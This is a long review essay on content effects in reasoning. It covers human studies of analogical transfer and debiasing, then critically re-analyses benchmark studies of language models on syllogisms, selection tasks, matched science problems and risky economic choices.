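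People sometimes reason badly about a subject because they are missing a fact about it. If $x = 5$ then $x^2 = 25$, and someone told that $x^2 = 25$ may conclude that $x = 5$ unless they think of $-5$. A person who recalls this counterexample will avoid what looks like a mistake in logic without knowing any more logic. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that adults who knew more examples reasoned better about such statements in algebra, and that training designed to increase their knowledge of examples improved their reasoning.

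### The general, the fire chief and the tumour

A puzzle that Karl Duncker published in 1945 most clearly separates knowing a solution from noticing that it applies. A doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at full strength they would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. At low strength they harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

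Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story before the tumour problem. In the story, a general must capture a fortress, but mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, report that typically about 10% of people find the solution to the tumour problem with no story, about 30% after reading one, and about 75% once the experimenter suggests using it. So nearly half of the participants could use the story to solve the problem but didn't think to do so until it was suggested.

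Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, looked for ways to get people to recall the story about the general when solving the tumour problem. Stating the underlying principle alongside that single story helped little. It helped more to add a second story, in which a fire chief has neighbours surround a burning shed and throw their buckets of water all at once, and to ask people how the two stories were alike. Among 143 students who compared both stories, 62% of those whose stories also stated the principle solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 40% of the others. A stated rule therefore seems to help more when people have examples to connect it to, as with the gumballs.

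Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested how long the benefit lasts.

| What students did before the tumour problem | Delay | Solved it without a hint | Solved it with or without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read two stories | None | 16% | 74% |
| Read and compared two stories | None | 47% | 68% |
| Read and compared two stories | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
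| Read and compared two stories | 1 week | 7% | 47% |
| Studied three examples with detailed questions | 1 week | 74% | 91% |

With no delay, comparing the stories tripled the share of students who solved the problem unprompted, but it did not raise the total. The comparison seems to have helped them notice the connection rather than understand the solution. (There were only 19 students in each of these groups.)

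Half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire removed nearly all of the benefit students showed without prompting, and a week's delay was hardly worse. Catrambone and Holyoak suggest that the change of context reduced the benefit more than the passing of time did. Most of the students tested after half an hour could still use the stories when told to.

The last row shows that the loss is avoidable. The 23 students in that experiment studied a third example, answered pointed questions about each story's goal, obstacle and method, and read a tumour problem that said the rays must arrive "all at once". Because the experiment combined these changes, it cannot show which mattered. An earlier experiment suggests that the wording was important. Among students with similarly thorough training, 53% solved the reworded problem without a hint, compared with 18% for the original. If so, the training may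 help less in real life, where problems are not reworded to resemble the lesson.

There is better evidence for giving people several examples than for making the examples as different as possible. In the experiment with the 30-minute and one-week delays, some students read two military stories, some read two about fires and some read one of each, and it made no difference which pair they read. Very few students in any of these groups solved the problem unprompted, so this was a weak test. A couple of years later, Novick and Holyoak (1991) still called the evidence equivocal on the broader question of whether people form a general schema by solving one problem through analogy with another.

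Surface resemblance can account for much of the success that seems to come from training. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students tried to work out how to use lasers to mend the filament inside a sealed lightbulb without breaking the glass. No one mentioned the textbook, yet 81% found the solution, compared with 10% of ten students who had used other books. The laser resembles the X-rays in the tumour problem much more than an army does. If the new problems in a test look like the lesson, a high score may only mean that people recognised the resemblance.

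*Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) describes the same gap more generally. People typically apply a past solution well once they have it in mind, but often fail to recall it in a new context. Comparing examples makes their shared structure easier to carry over. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people are more likely to retain that structure if it has a label.

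### Debiasing games and an unannounced test

Recent training targets specific biases instead of single rules. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game and an instructional video, each used once, against six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% at both times. But people taking a second bias questionnaire from the same researchers have a strong cue to watch for bias, so the result is better evidence that they remember the training than that they would notice bias without such a cue.

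In a 2021 literature review, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether debiasing lasted for at least two weeks or carried over to different tasks and contexts. All 12 tested retention, mostly after training with games, and only one also tested transfer.

In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether training against confirmation bias carries over when students get no cue to apply it. They trained 290 graduate students, who also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The course timetable determined which came first, and nobody told the students that the two were related. Those who trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. Their written analyses suggested that they had tested that hypothesis in a less one-sided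 way.

This is the best evidence that a short debiasing lesson can help people with an unfamiliar problem without a reminder. The timetable didn't assign students quite at random, though they had no obvious way to choose their slot because of the case. The larger limitation is that everyone solved the same case, so the benefit might be smaller when the missing evidence is harder to spot.

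## Tests of language models on logic and science problems with matched structure

People may remember one version of an argument when they judge the next, so psychologists often give each version to a different group. A language model can answer every version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the others. This lets researchers compare a model's answers on hundreds of matched problems, though they still have to check that the problems really match.

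### The first comparisons with people

Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and their colleagues released an early comparison in 2022 and published a version with newer models in 2024. They wrote new problems, so that no model could have seen them in training, and gave them to people and to five models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5.

The models did well on the simple inferences about puddles and seas, and content made no detectable difference to their accuracy. But they were generally less confident when the conclusion contradicted common knowledge, with confidence measured by how much more probable a model's preferred answer was than the alternative. So a test that counts only right answers can miss a content effect on easy problems.

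All five models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied more on believability than on logic. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted many invalid ones. When the arguments used nonsense words, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call them valid whatever their form, so nonsense is not always a neutral baseline.

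On the selection task, three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the other two showed the same tendency less reliably. The task required choosing exactly two cards, so a random guess was right one time in six. Anyone who wanted to turn over only the D had to add another card, so these scores aren't comparable with those from experiments that allow any number of cards.

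The models were generally more accurate than people on this task and made different mistakes. People more often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card for which the "if" part was false. So although models and people both do better with realistic rules, this similarity is weak evidence that they reason in the same way.

### A score for belief bias

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* reduces the effect of believability to one number. If $A$ is a model's accuracy on a group of syllogisms, the content-effect score is

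$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, believable}} - A_{\text{valid, unbelievable}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, unbelievable}} - A_{\text{invalid, believable}})\right]$$

A model that judges validity entirely by believability scores 100 points. The study tested ten models on arguments built from sets of terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Two of the models had these accuracies:

| | Qwen2.5-32B, answer only | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, answer only | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
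|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| CE, in points | 34.8 | 9.5 | 21.3 | 1.8 |

For Qwen2.5-32B without written reasoning, the calculation is (100.00 − 60.92 + 98.04 − 67.50)/2 = 34.8. (With written reasoning the study reports 9.6 and 1.4, which differ slightly from what its own accuracies give.)

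The same formula gives 65, 38.5 and 49.5 points for the three experiments that Evans and colleagues ran on people in 1983. The comparison is rough because the arguments were different, but it suggests that Qwen2.5-32B is slightly less biased than the least biased of those groups and Qwen3-14B is much less biased.

A single number doesn't always show what kind of mistake a model makes. Believability changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 36 points on valid arguments and by 6 on invalid ones, whereas in people it mattered more for invalid arguments. A model that calls every argument valid has a CE of zero, so a CE of zero doesn't imply good reasoning.

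If a set of problems is unbalanced, a model that tends to answer "invalid" can appear to have belief bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, made up of 40 originals and versions of them with nonsense words, swapped premises, or both. They measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and believability agree minus accuracy when they conflict. The gap averaged 10.8 points across the models and was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

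However, they counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems on which logic and believability agree are invalid arguments, compared with only 20 of the 78 on which they conflict. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore show a gap of 52 points without taking believability into account. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so most of its gap probably comes from a tendency to answer "invalid".

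The imbalance matters little for models that rarely make mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 were all at least 99% accurate, with gaps below 2 points. They also gave the same verdict on an argument and its nonsense version at least 96% of the time, which is a more direct check. These four models therefore showed almost no content effect on ordinary syllogisms.

### Rules about conduct and rules about cards

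The selection task still produced large differences in models that rarely fail a syllogism. Abe and colleagues gave nine open-weight models 80 problems with deontic rules and 80 with descriptive ones. Every model did better on the deontic rules under every prompt, by between 5 and 41 points. Four of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. With no examples in the prompt, the accuracies of these four were:

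| Reasoning model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |

The descriptive rules join unrelated terms, such as spirals and primary colours, while many of the deontic rules describe a sensible policy. The two sets therefore differ in meaningfulness as well as in whether they state what must be done. Meaningfulness may not explain the whole gap, since some of the deontic rules are also odd. For example, one requires a lawyer to file a document with the court if a car is not in front of the building. A cleaner comparison would add sensible descriptive rules, such as one about which trains stop at which stations, to test whether the gap remains.

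The scoring may explain more of the gap, because an answer counted as correct only if the model chose both right cards and no others. On descriptive rules, gpt-oss-120b chose the card for the "if" part every time and the card contradicting the "then" part 95% of the time. At least 25 of the 30 percentage points it lost therefore came from adding an unnecessary card.

Some of those extra cards were arguably necessary. In Wason's version, participants know that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Abe and colleagues' basic prompt did not specify what could appear on each side. Under one of their rules, a card without a musical note has no feeling word on its other side. If both sides can carry words, the card showing "Fast" might have "Sad" on the back, which would break the rule. So there was a good reason to turn this card over, but Abe and colleagues marked it as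 an error when gpt-oss-120b did.

The ambiguity probably affects descriptive rules more than rules about what someone must do. In a story about a guard who must unlock a door when it is sunny, one side of the card naturally shows the weather and the other shows what the guard did. Some of the apparently worse reasoning about descriptive rules may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vaguer question.

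The advantage for deontic content (what people must or may do) also depends on the task. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning about such content with reasoning about what is certain or possible. On syllogisms, GPT-4o got 78% of the problems about duties right and 63% of those about certainty. On inferences from a single premise, such as from "must" to "may", it got 84% right for duties and 94% for certainty. All five models tested did worse on duties than on certainty in these single-premise problems.

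That reversal is hard to interpret because the problems about duties included three extra patterns that logicians dispute. One of the standard patterns also makes it hard to interpret. According to the answer key, "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected this on the grounds that a choice implies being free not to, which is how most people would understand the sentence.

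Ozeki and colleagues also found ordinary content effects within the problems about duties. On the single-premise inferences, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they conflicted with it. They report the opposite pattern for one model, Phi-4, but Phi-4's percentages fit the number of problems in each group only if two entries in the table are swapped.

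### When written reasoning helps

Across the ten models in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, written reasoning significantly reduced the content effect on syllogisms but not on the selection task. The table gives the accuracy of the five models that Abe and colleagues tested both with and without a request to think step by step.

| Model | Answer only: deontic / descriptive | Gap | Written reasoning: deontic / descriptive | Gap |
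|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% / 12.5% | 5 | 38.8% / 18.8% | 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% / 28.7% | 30 | 43.8% / 10.0% | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% / 38.8% | 39 | 62.5% / 37.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% / 52.5% | 10 | 83.8% / 45.0% | 39 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% / 21.2% | 15 | 57.5% / 41.2% | 16 |

With written reasoning, the gap between deontic rules (rules about conduct) and descriptive ones grew in four of the five models, though only slightly in OLMo 2. Llama 3.3 70B improved by 21 points on deontic rules and got worse on descriptive ones, so a researcher who tested it only on deontic rules would have concluded that written reasoning helped a great deal.

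The difference probably arises because a syllogism leaves little to interpret. The premises are given and the question is whether the conclusion must follow, so writing out the steps helps a model check the form of the argument. In the selection task, the model first has to work out what the rule claims and what might be on the back of each card. If it gets this wrong, careful reasoning afterwards won't help. Ozeki and colleagues saw a similar pattern when written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on syllogisms about duties from 78% to 86% but changed no model's accuracy on single-premise inferences about duties by more than 4 points. A mistake in an intermediate step often led to a wrong conclusion.

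Two results on written reasoning are too weak to use. Poddar and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step thinking made no difference, but their prompt also told models to reply with exactly one word. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, report that Llama 4 Maverick's content effect was 3.8 points with plain examples and 10.1 with examples that included worked reasoning. They tested about 200 syllogisms, few enough that chance alone can produce differences of several points.

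### Translating arguments into symbols

One way to keep content from misleading a model is to remove the content before the argument is judged. Several teams tried this in SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition on judging syllogisms that rewarded both high accuracy and a low content effect.

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form with letters, such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." An ordinary program then looked the form up in a list of valid ones. This method got every argument right in English, and also in the multilingual part once the model had translated words such as "all" and "some" into English. Gemini 3 Flash alone was already 98.4% accurate in English and 96.9% in the multilingual part, so there was little room for improvement.

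Translation helped a smaller model more. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 4B translate each sentence into a logical formula separately, so it never had to judge the whole argument. A theorem prover, a program that checks what follows from a set of formulas, then judged the argument. Accuracy on their validation problems was 96%, compared with 84% when the same model judged the arguments directly. When the model also did the prover's job, accuracy fell to 79%. It was evidently much better at translating sentences than at working out what follows from them.

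A program that processes only letters can't be affected by whether a conclusion is believable, but the model that translates the argument into letters can still make mistakes. Akinfaderin and Diallo used a logic solver in the same way and found that it rejected about half of all valid arguments, because after a small translation error the conclusion usually no longer follows from the premises. In one case, the model seems to have read "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "No humans are made of glass".

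The final system took a vote among five combinations of model and prompt and used the solver only when the vote was three to two. The solver's answer replaced the majority's in 30 cases and was correct in 19. That raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%, but 19 out of 30 is not clearly better than chance.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the translation was correct. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with an argument whose first premise is that some housecats enjoy chasing mice. The translation they print turns this premise into "All B are A", where B stands for felines and A for animals. The verdict is still right because the original argument and the mistranslated one are both invalid.

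Translating arguments into symbols also requires choosing a standard of validity. Take the argument "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats." It is valid in Aristotle's logic, which assumes that canines exist. In modern logic, it is invalid unless we add the premise that canines exist. The competition followed Aristotle, so both teams that used provers had to add the assumption.

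Kartáč and colleagues attributed 10 of their system's 21 remaining errors on the validation problems to wrong labels in the answer key, 9 to logical ambiguities of this kind, and 2 to clear mistakes by the system.

### How noise affects the competition score

The competition ranked entries by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

with accuracy and CE both on a scale from 0 to 100. This CE is not the one defined earlier. It averages four gaps in accuracy and ignores their direction. Two of the gaps are between believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity, and the other two are between valid and invalid arguments of the same believability.

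The second pair of gaps has nothing to do with content. Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver, used alone, correctly judged 51% of valid believable arguments, 54% of valid unbelievable ones, 98% of invalid believable ones and 97% of invalid unbelievable ones. Believability hardly affected its accuracy, and the earlier formula gives a CE of −2. The competition's formula gave it 26 because the solver called only about half of the valid arguments valid.

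Ignoring the direction of the gaps creates a second problem. If a model's true accuracy is the same in all four groups, chance will still make the measured accuracies differ, and these differences can't cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues show that a model with no content effect and accuracy $a$ (as a fraction) should expect a measured CE of about

$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of arguments in each group. The English test had 191 arguments, or about 48 per group, so an unbiased model that is 98% accurate should expect a CE of about 2.3. Its score would then be about 45, compared with 100 for a perfect model. A single mistake on this test is enough to lower the score from 100 to about 58.

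Gemini 3 Flash on its own had a content effect (CE) of 2.1, about what an unbiased model with the same accuracy would get by chance. Muhamad and colleagues thought two of its few mistakes came from accepting plausible conclusions. They may be right, but there are too few errors to establish a general tendency. Kartáč and colleagues compared the submissions for the English test with simulated unbiased models and found that only four had a significantly larger CE than the simulations.

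Some of the other systems may still have had content effects, because a test with 48 arguments per group would often miss a real effect of 2 or 3 points. The ranking does little to show which systems have one. Gemini 3 Flash is the newest model that any of these studies tested on judging arguments by itself, so they do not measure how often the strongest models of late 2026 make such errors.

### Science problems in matched pairs

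A syllogism contains every fact needed to solve it, whereas a science problem usually requires knowledge that isn't in the question. Abdaljalil and colleagues designed ISOSCI to separate this knowledge from reasoning. They took problems mostly from existing science tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write counterparts in other sciences. Three models then rated each pair on whether the logic matched, the knowledge differed, the difficulty was similar and both questions were complete. Of 429 candidate pairs, 217 passed, and the final set has 144.

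They then made five comparisons between a model set up for reasoning and a standard one. In two, they used the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, and in the other three they used different models. They counted a gain when the reasoning version solved a problem that the standard version got wrong. Counting each pair of problems once per comparison, there were 69 cases with at least one gain, and in 63 of them the model gained on only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that 91% of the gains depended on knowledge, since better reasoning should have helped with both problems.

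That conclusion doesn't follow, because rare gains would mostly fall on one problem of a pair even if they were unrelated to each other. The five comparisons cover 5 × 144 = 720 cases. The reasoning version gained on the original problem in 47 of them and on its partner in 28. If these gains were independent, the expected number of cases with a gain on both would be

$$720 \times \frac{47}{720} \times \frac{28}{720} \approx 1.8$$

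By chance alone, about 97% of the cases with a gain would have it on only one problem, compared with the 91% found. Six cases had gains on both problems, about three times the number expected by chance, which is slight evidence that something shared by the two problems helped. That evidence is weaker still because four of the six came from one comparison between two different models.

A joint gain is also possible only when the standard model fails both problems in a pair. GPT-4o-mini got 61.5% of the problems right. If its failures were unrelated, it would fail both problems in about 21 of the 144 pairs and exactly one in about 68. In those 68 pairs, even a general improvement in reasoning could produce a gain on only one problem.

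Switching on reasoning may have improved accuracy very little. With it on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had previously got wrong but missed 20 it had previously got right. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the numbers were 8 and 9. These nearly equal gains and losses look like random variation in a model's answers. The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step in both modes, so even the standard versions wrote out some reasoning.

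About 23% of responses across ISOSCI and three other science tests were invalid, often because the model reached the length limit before finishing. On ISOSCI, Qwen3-32B gave 88 invalid responses out of 288 with reasoning on and 86 with it off. The main analysis counted invalid responses as wrong, so some gains may only mean that the model finished its answer in one mode but not the other. When Abdaljalil and colleagues rechecked three comparisons without the invalid responses, the share of one-sided gains barely changed, but that share still has to be compared with what chance would predict.

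The reasoning model o3-mini scored 25 points below GPT-4o-mini on ISOSCI, which is hard to believe. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the gap to worse retrieval of knowledge. But o3-mini also got 65% of the physics questions right on a graduate-level test and only 44% on an easier one. Missing knowledge would not normally produce that pattern, though a fault in how the program extracted or graded the answers could.

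Some of the pairs also have faults. In one pair, the first problem asks for the probability that the average oxygen intake of 47 people falls within a certain range, and the second asks the same about the concentration of 36 salt solutions. Both need the same statistical formula, although the two problems in a pair are supposed to share no specialist knowledge. The answer key also gives 0.6247 for both, but the correct answer to the salt problem is about 0.878. A model that solves both correctly therefore gets credit only for the oxygen problem, and any gain on this pair would look one-sided.

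Adding the missing knowledge to the prompt would test the claim more directly. If a model fails the acid problem but solves it when given the formula, it probably lacked the formula or failed to recall it. If it still fails, the difficulty is in carrying out the steps.

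## Tests of language models on economic choices with matched payoffs

A single cautious choice is seldom an error, whether a model or a person makes it. Researchers who study models' economic choices therefore keep the payoffs fixed, change the story around them and see whether the choice changes. This works only if the payoffs are worth the same in every story, which they often aren't.

### Gains and losses in seven stories

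Payne tested five models: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each story cast the model as a coach, a chief executive, a mid-career worker or a head of state. Every story offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points, so each option was worth half a point on average. Each story had two versions, one about an opportunity to gain and one about a threat of loss. Each model answered each version 25 times.

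Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2, from safest to riskiest. The framing effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version. It can range from −2 to +2, and a positive number means riskier choices in the loss version, which is the usual human pattern. The last column below shows the mean effect across the five models.

| Story | Chose the safest option, gains | Chose the safest option, losses | Framing effect |
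|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | +0.43 |
| Naval crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | +0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | +0.19 |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −0.03 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −0.04 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −0.51 |

In the table, the sports story has by far the largest framing effect, about four times that of the border dispute, and the next largest is the reversed effect in the career story. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in Payne's abstract that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The results do show that the story matters a great deal, since the same three gambles produced effects in both directions.

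These are framing effects only if the two versions of a story describe the same problem. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach wants to win the title and cares about the average number of points only as far as it helps with that.

Suppose a tied game goes to extra time, which either team is equally likely to win. When the score is tied, the safe option wins for certain, the middle option wins 75% of the time and the riskiest wins 62.5% of the time. When the team is 15 points behind, none of the stated payoffs can prevent a loss, because stopping the opponents from scoring two more points still leaves the team 15 behind. The coach therefore loses nothing by choosing the all-out attack, which sounds as if it might score. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for choosing it.

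So a coach who maximises expected utility should play safe when level and gamble when far behind, just as a clinic should gamble for a patient who needs all 20 doses. This makes the study's largest effect very weak evidence of bias.

The reversed effect in the career story is also defensible. The loss version describes layoffs in a dying industry, and a person who may soon have no income has good reason to want a guaranteed job. In the border dispute, the aim in the loss version is to recover occupied land, while in the gain version the crisis is an excuse to take more control. In one answer, o3 chose to match the other side's forces because settling for half would reward the incursion, and because a proportionate response was legally defensible as self-defence. Both reasons are weaker when the aim is expansion. The human disease problem doesn't have differences like these to justify different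 choices, since its two versions end with the same number of people alive.

The French story is a cleaner comparison because it is a translation of the English border dispute. The models chose the riskiest option in 12 of 245 French answers and in none of 240 English ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but only one translation was tested, so a few French words could have caused it.

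Payne also removed the stories and gave two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the gambles in mathematical notation. The framing effects disappeared, and 396 of 400 answers expressed indifference between the options. When the models had to choose, they always took the sure half point.

Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language of the stories. But the mathematical version set the value of a change equal to its size, $V(\Delta) = \Delta$, which makes the chooser risk neutral by definition. A framing effect would have been an error in applying that formula, so its absence shows only that the models could follow the formula. The forced choices are a little more informative, though the sure option was always listed first, which may have led the models to choose it more often. A better control would present the gambles without the stories or a rule for valuing them.

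### Beliefs and preferences in older models

A classic pair of choices avoids the problem with the stories because the final outcomes are identical to the dollar. Someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Someone who has just received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In total, both choices are between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first choice but gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory.

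Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 this question and 15 others, and collected 100 answers per question from each model. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human pattern every time. Llama 3 70B took the sure option every time in both versions.

Six of the questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten were about beliefs, such as neglect of base rates. Newer large models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than the previous generation on belief questions, but 23 points less often on preference questions. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, large models gave rational answers 24 points more often on beliefs and 33 points less often on preferences. Their answers about preferences were also more human-like, although that difference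 could be due to chance.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find statistical truths, but they tested neither idea. The results may instead reflect discussions of these questions in the models' training data. Textbooks give a correct answer to the belief questions, but the preference questions are best known for how most people answer them. A model that repeated its training data might therefore look rational about beliefs and human about preferences.

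A forecasting task makes recall a less likely explanation for the results on beliefs. The models saw charts of newly simulated numbers, in which each value was a fixed share of the one before, plus noise. If that share is 0.2, a value of 100 leads on average to 20 at the next step and almost nothing after five steps. People tend to expect too much of the original value to persist. The smaller models made the same mistake. The large models forecast the next value about correctly but made the mistake when forecasting five steps ahead.

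The comparison by size is weaker than it looks, because Bini and colleagues count GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although it scored higher on a general knowledge test and its size is not public. They also asked only six preference questions. Asking each one 100 times gives a precise result for that question but provides little evidence about preferences in general. On the gain and loss question, they count a model's answers as rational only if it takes the sure option both times. A model that gambled both times would be just as consistent with expected utility, but its answers would count as neither rational nor human-like.

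### A score for consistent choices

Economists can also test whether a set of choices is consistent without assuming how cautious the chooser should be. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave four models 25 rounds of a budgeting task. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two accounts and was told that only one of them, picked at random, would pay out. The accounts had different exchange rates, which changed each round.

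A model might have 100 points to spend in each of two rounds. In the first, a point buys 2 tokens in account A or 1 in account B, and in the second the rates are reversed. If the model puts everything into B in the first round and everything into A in the second, it ends up with 100 tokens each time. But in each round, it could have bought what it chose in the other round for only 50 points. If it prefers more tokens to fewer, no stable set of preferences explains both choices.

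The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how serious such contradictions are. Let $x_i$ be the tokens chosen in round $i$ and $p_i$ the cost of a token in each account. The choice of $x_i$ counts as evidence that the model prefers it to $x_j$ only if

$$p_i \cdot x_j \le e\,(p_i \cdot x_i)$$

With $e = 1$, every affordable alternative counts. Lowering $e$ excludes alternatives that were only slightly cheaper than the chosen option. The CCEI is the highest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear, which is 0.5 in the example. A score of 1 means that some stable set of preferences could explain every choice.

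GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000 on this task, Qwen2.5-7B 0.980 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.953. People's averages in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. When the models instead divided points between themselves and another player, all four scored at least 0.968.

A model can score high in two content domains and still have different preferences in each. A risk-neutral model would put all its points into the account with the better exchange rate, while an extremely cautious one would divide them so that both accounts yielded the same amount, whatever the rates. Both would get a perfect score of 1, so a model could score 1 in both domains while being risk neutral with tokens and extremely cautious with medicine.

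Wang and colleagues found something similar when they assigned models personas, such as an occupation. The personas changed the models' choices in games about sharing and risk but had no significant effect on their CCEI. To compare preferences, a researcher could calculate a single CCEI from the choices in both domains, as long as the amounts were comparable. If the combined score fell well below the separate ones, the preferences would differ.

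### Certainty equivalents in recent models

A certainty equivalent gives a more direct comparison because it measures how cautious the model is. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues used it in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026) to test nine models, most of them released in 2026. In the basic version, the model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or none and a sure amount, which varies from 5 to 15. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount at which the model would take either option half the time.

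A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and is indifferent at 10. If it always takes the sure tokens at 10, its certainty equivalent is estimated as 9.5, the midpoint, so 9.5 counts as risk neutral in this test. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The newer models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues changed the order of the options, reworded the prompt in 37 ways and added 31 sentences, including a remark that it was Tuesday. The answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 0.95 tokens when the order changed, and by 1.46 when it saw all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as the most stable,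 but their figures measure variation, so higher figures mean less stability.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that models are becoming steadier because more of them calculate the expected value of each option and choose the larger, which gives the same result however the question is worded. In support of this, older models came closer to risk neutrality when they were given the options side by side or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

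A model's choices can also stay the same across different wordings because it follows a different rule. In some stories, a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models that were cautious in these stories remained so almost regardless of the wording. The choices of these models varied much more with the wording in stories where a low outcome only meant less revenue or fewer trips, because the models had to judge how much that mattered.

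Some recent models are risk-averse even without a story. An even chance of $400 or nothing has an expected value of $200, but GLM-5.2's certainty equivalent was about $65 and Llama 4 Maverick's was about $123.

### Larger stakes and other people's tokens

In another test, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times the average, with equal probability. The risk premium is the share of the average that a model would give up to avoid the gamble.

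| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |

It can be consistent to be more cautious at higher stakes. Someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility should pay almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble, but should give up about 13% of the average to avoid the $10 million one. Opus 5 and Gemini come close to that at the highest stakes. Their caution at the lowest stakes is harder to justify. A 5% premium means accepting $9.50 instead of an even chance of $5 or $15, which under the same utility makes sense only for someone whose total wealth is about $15.

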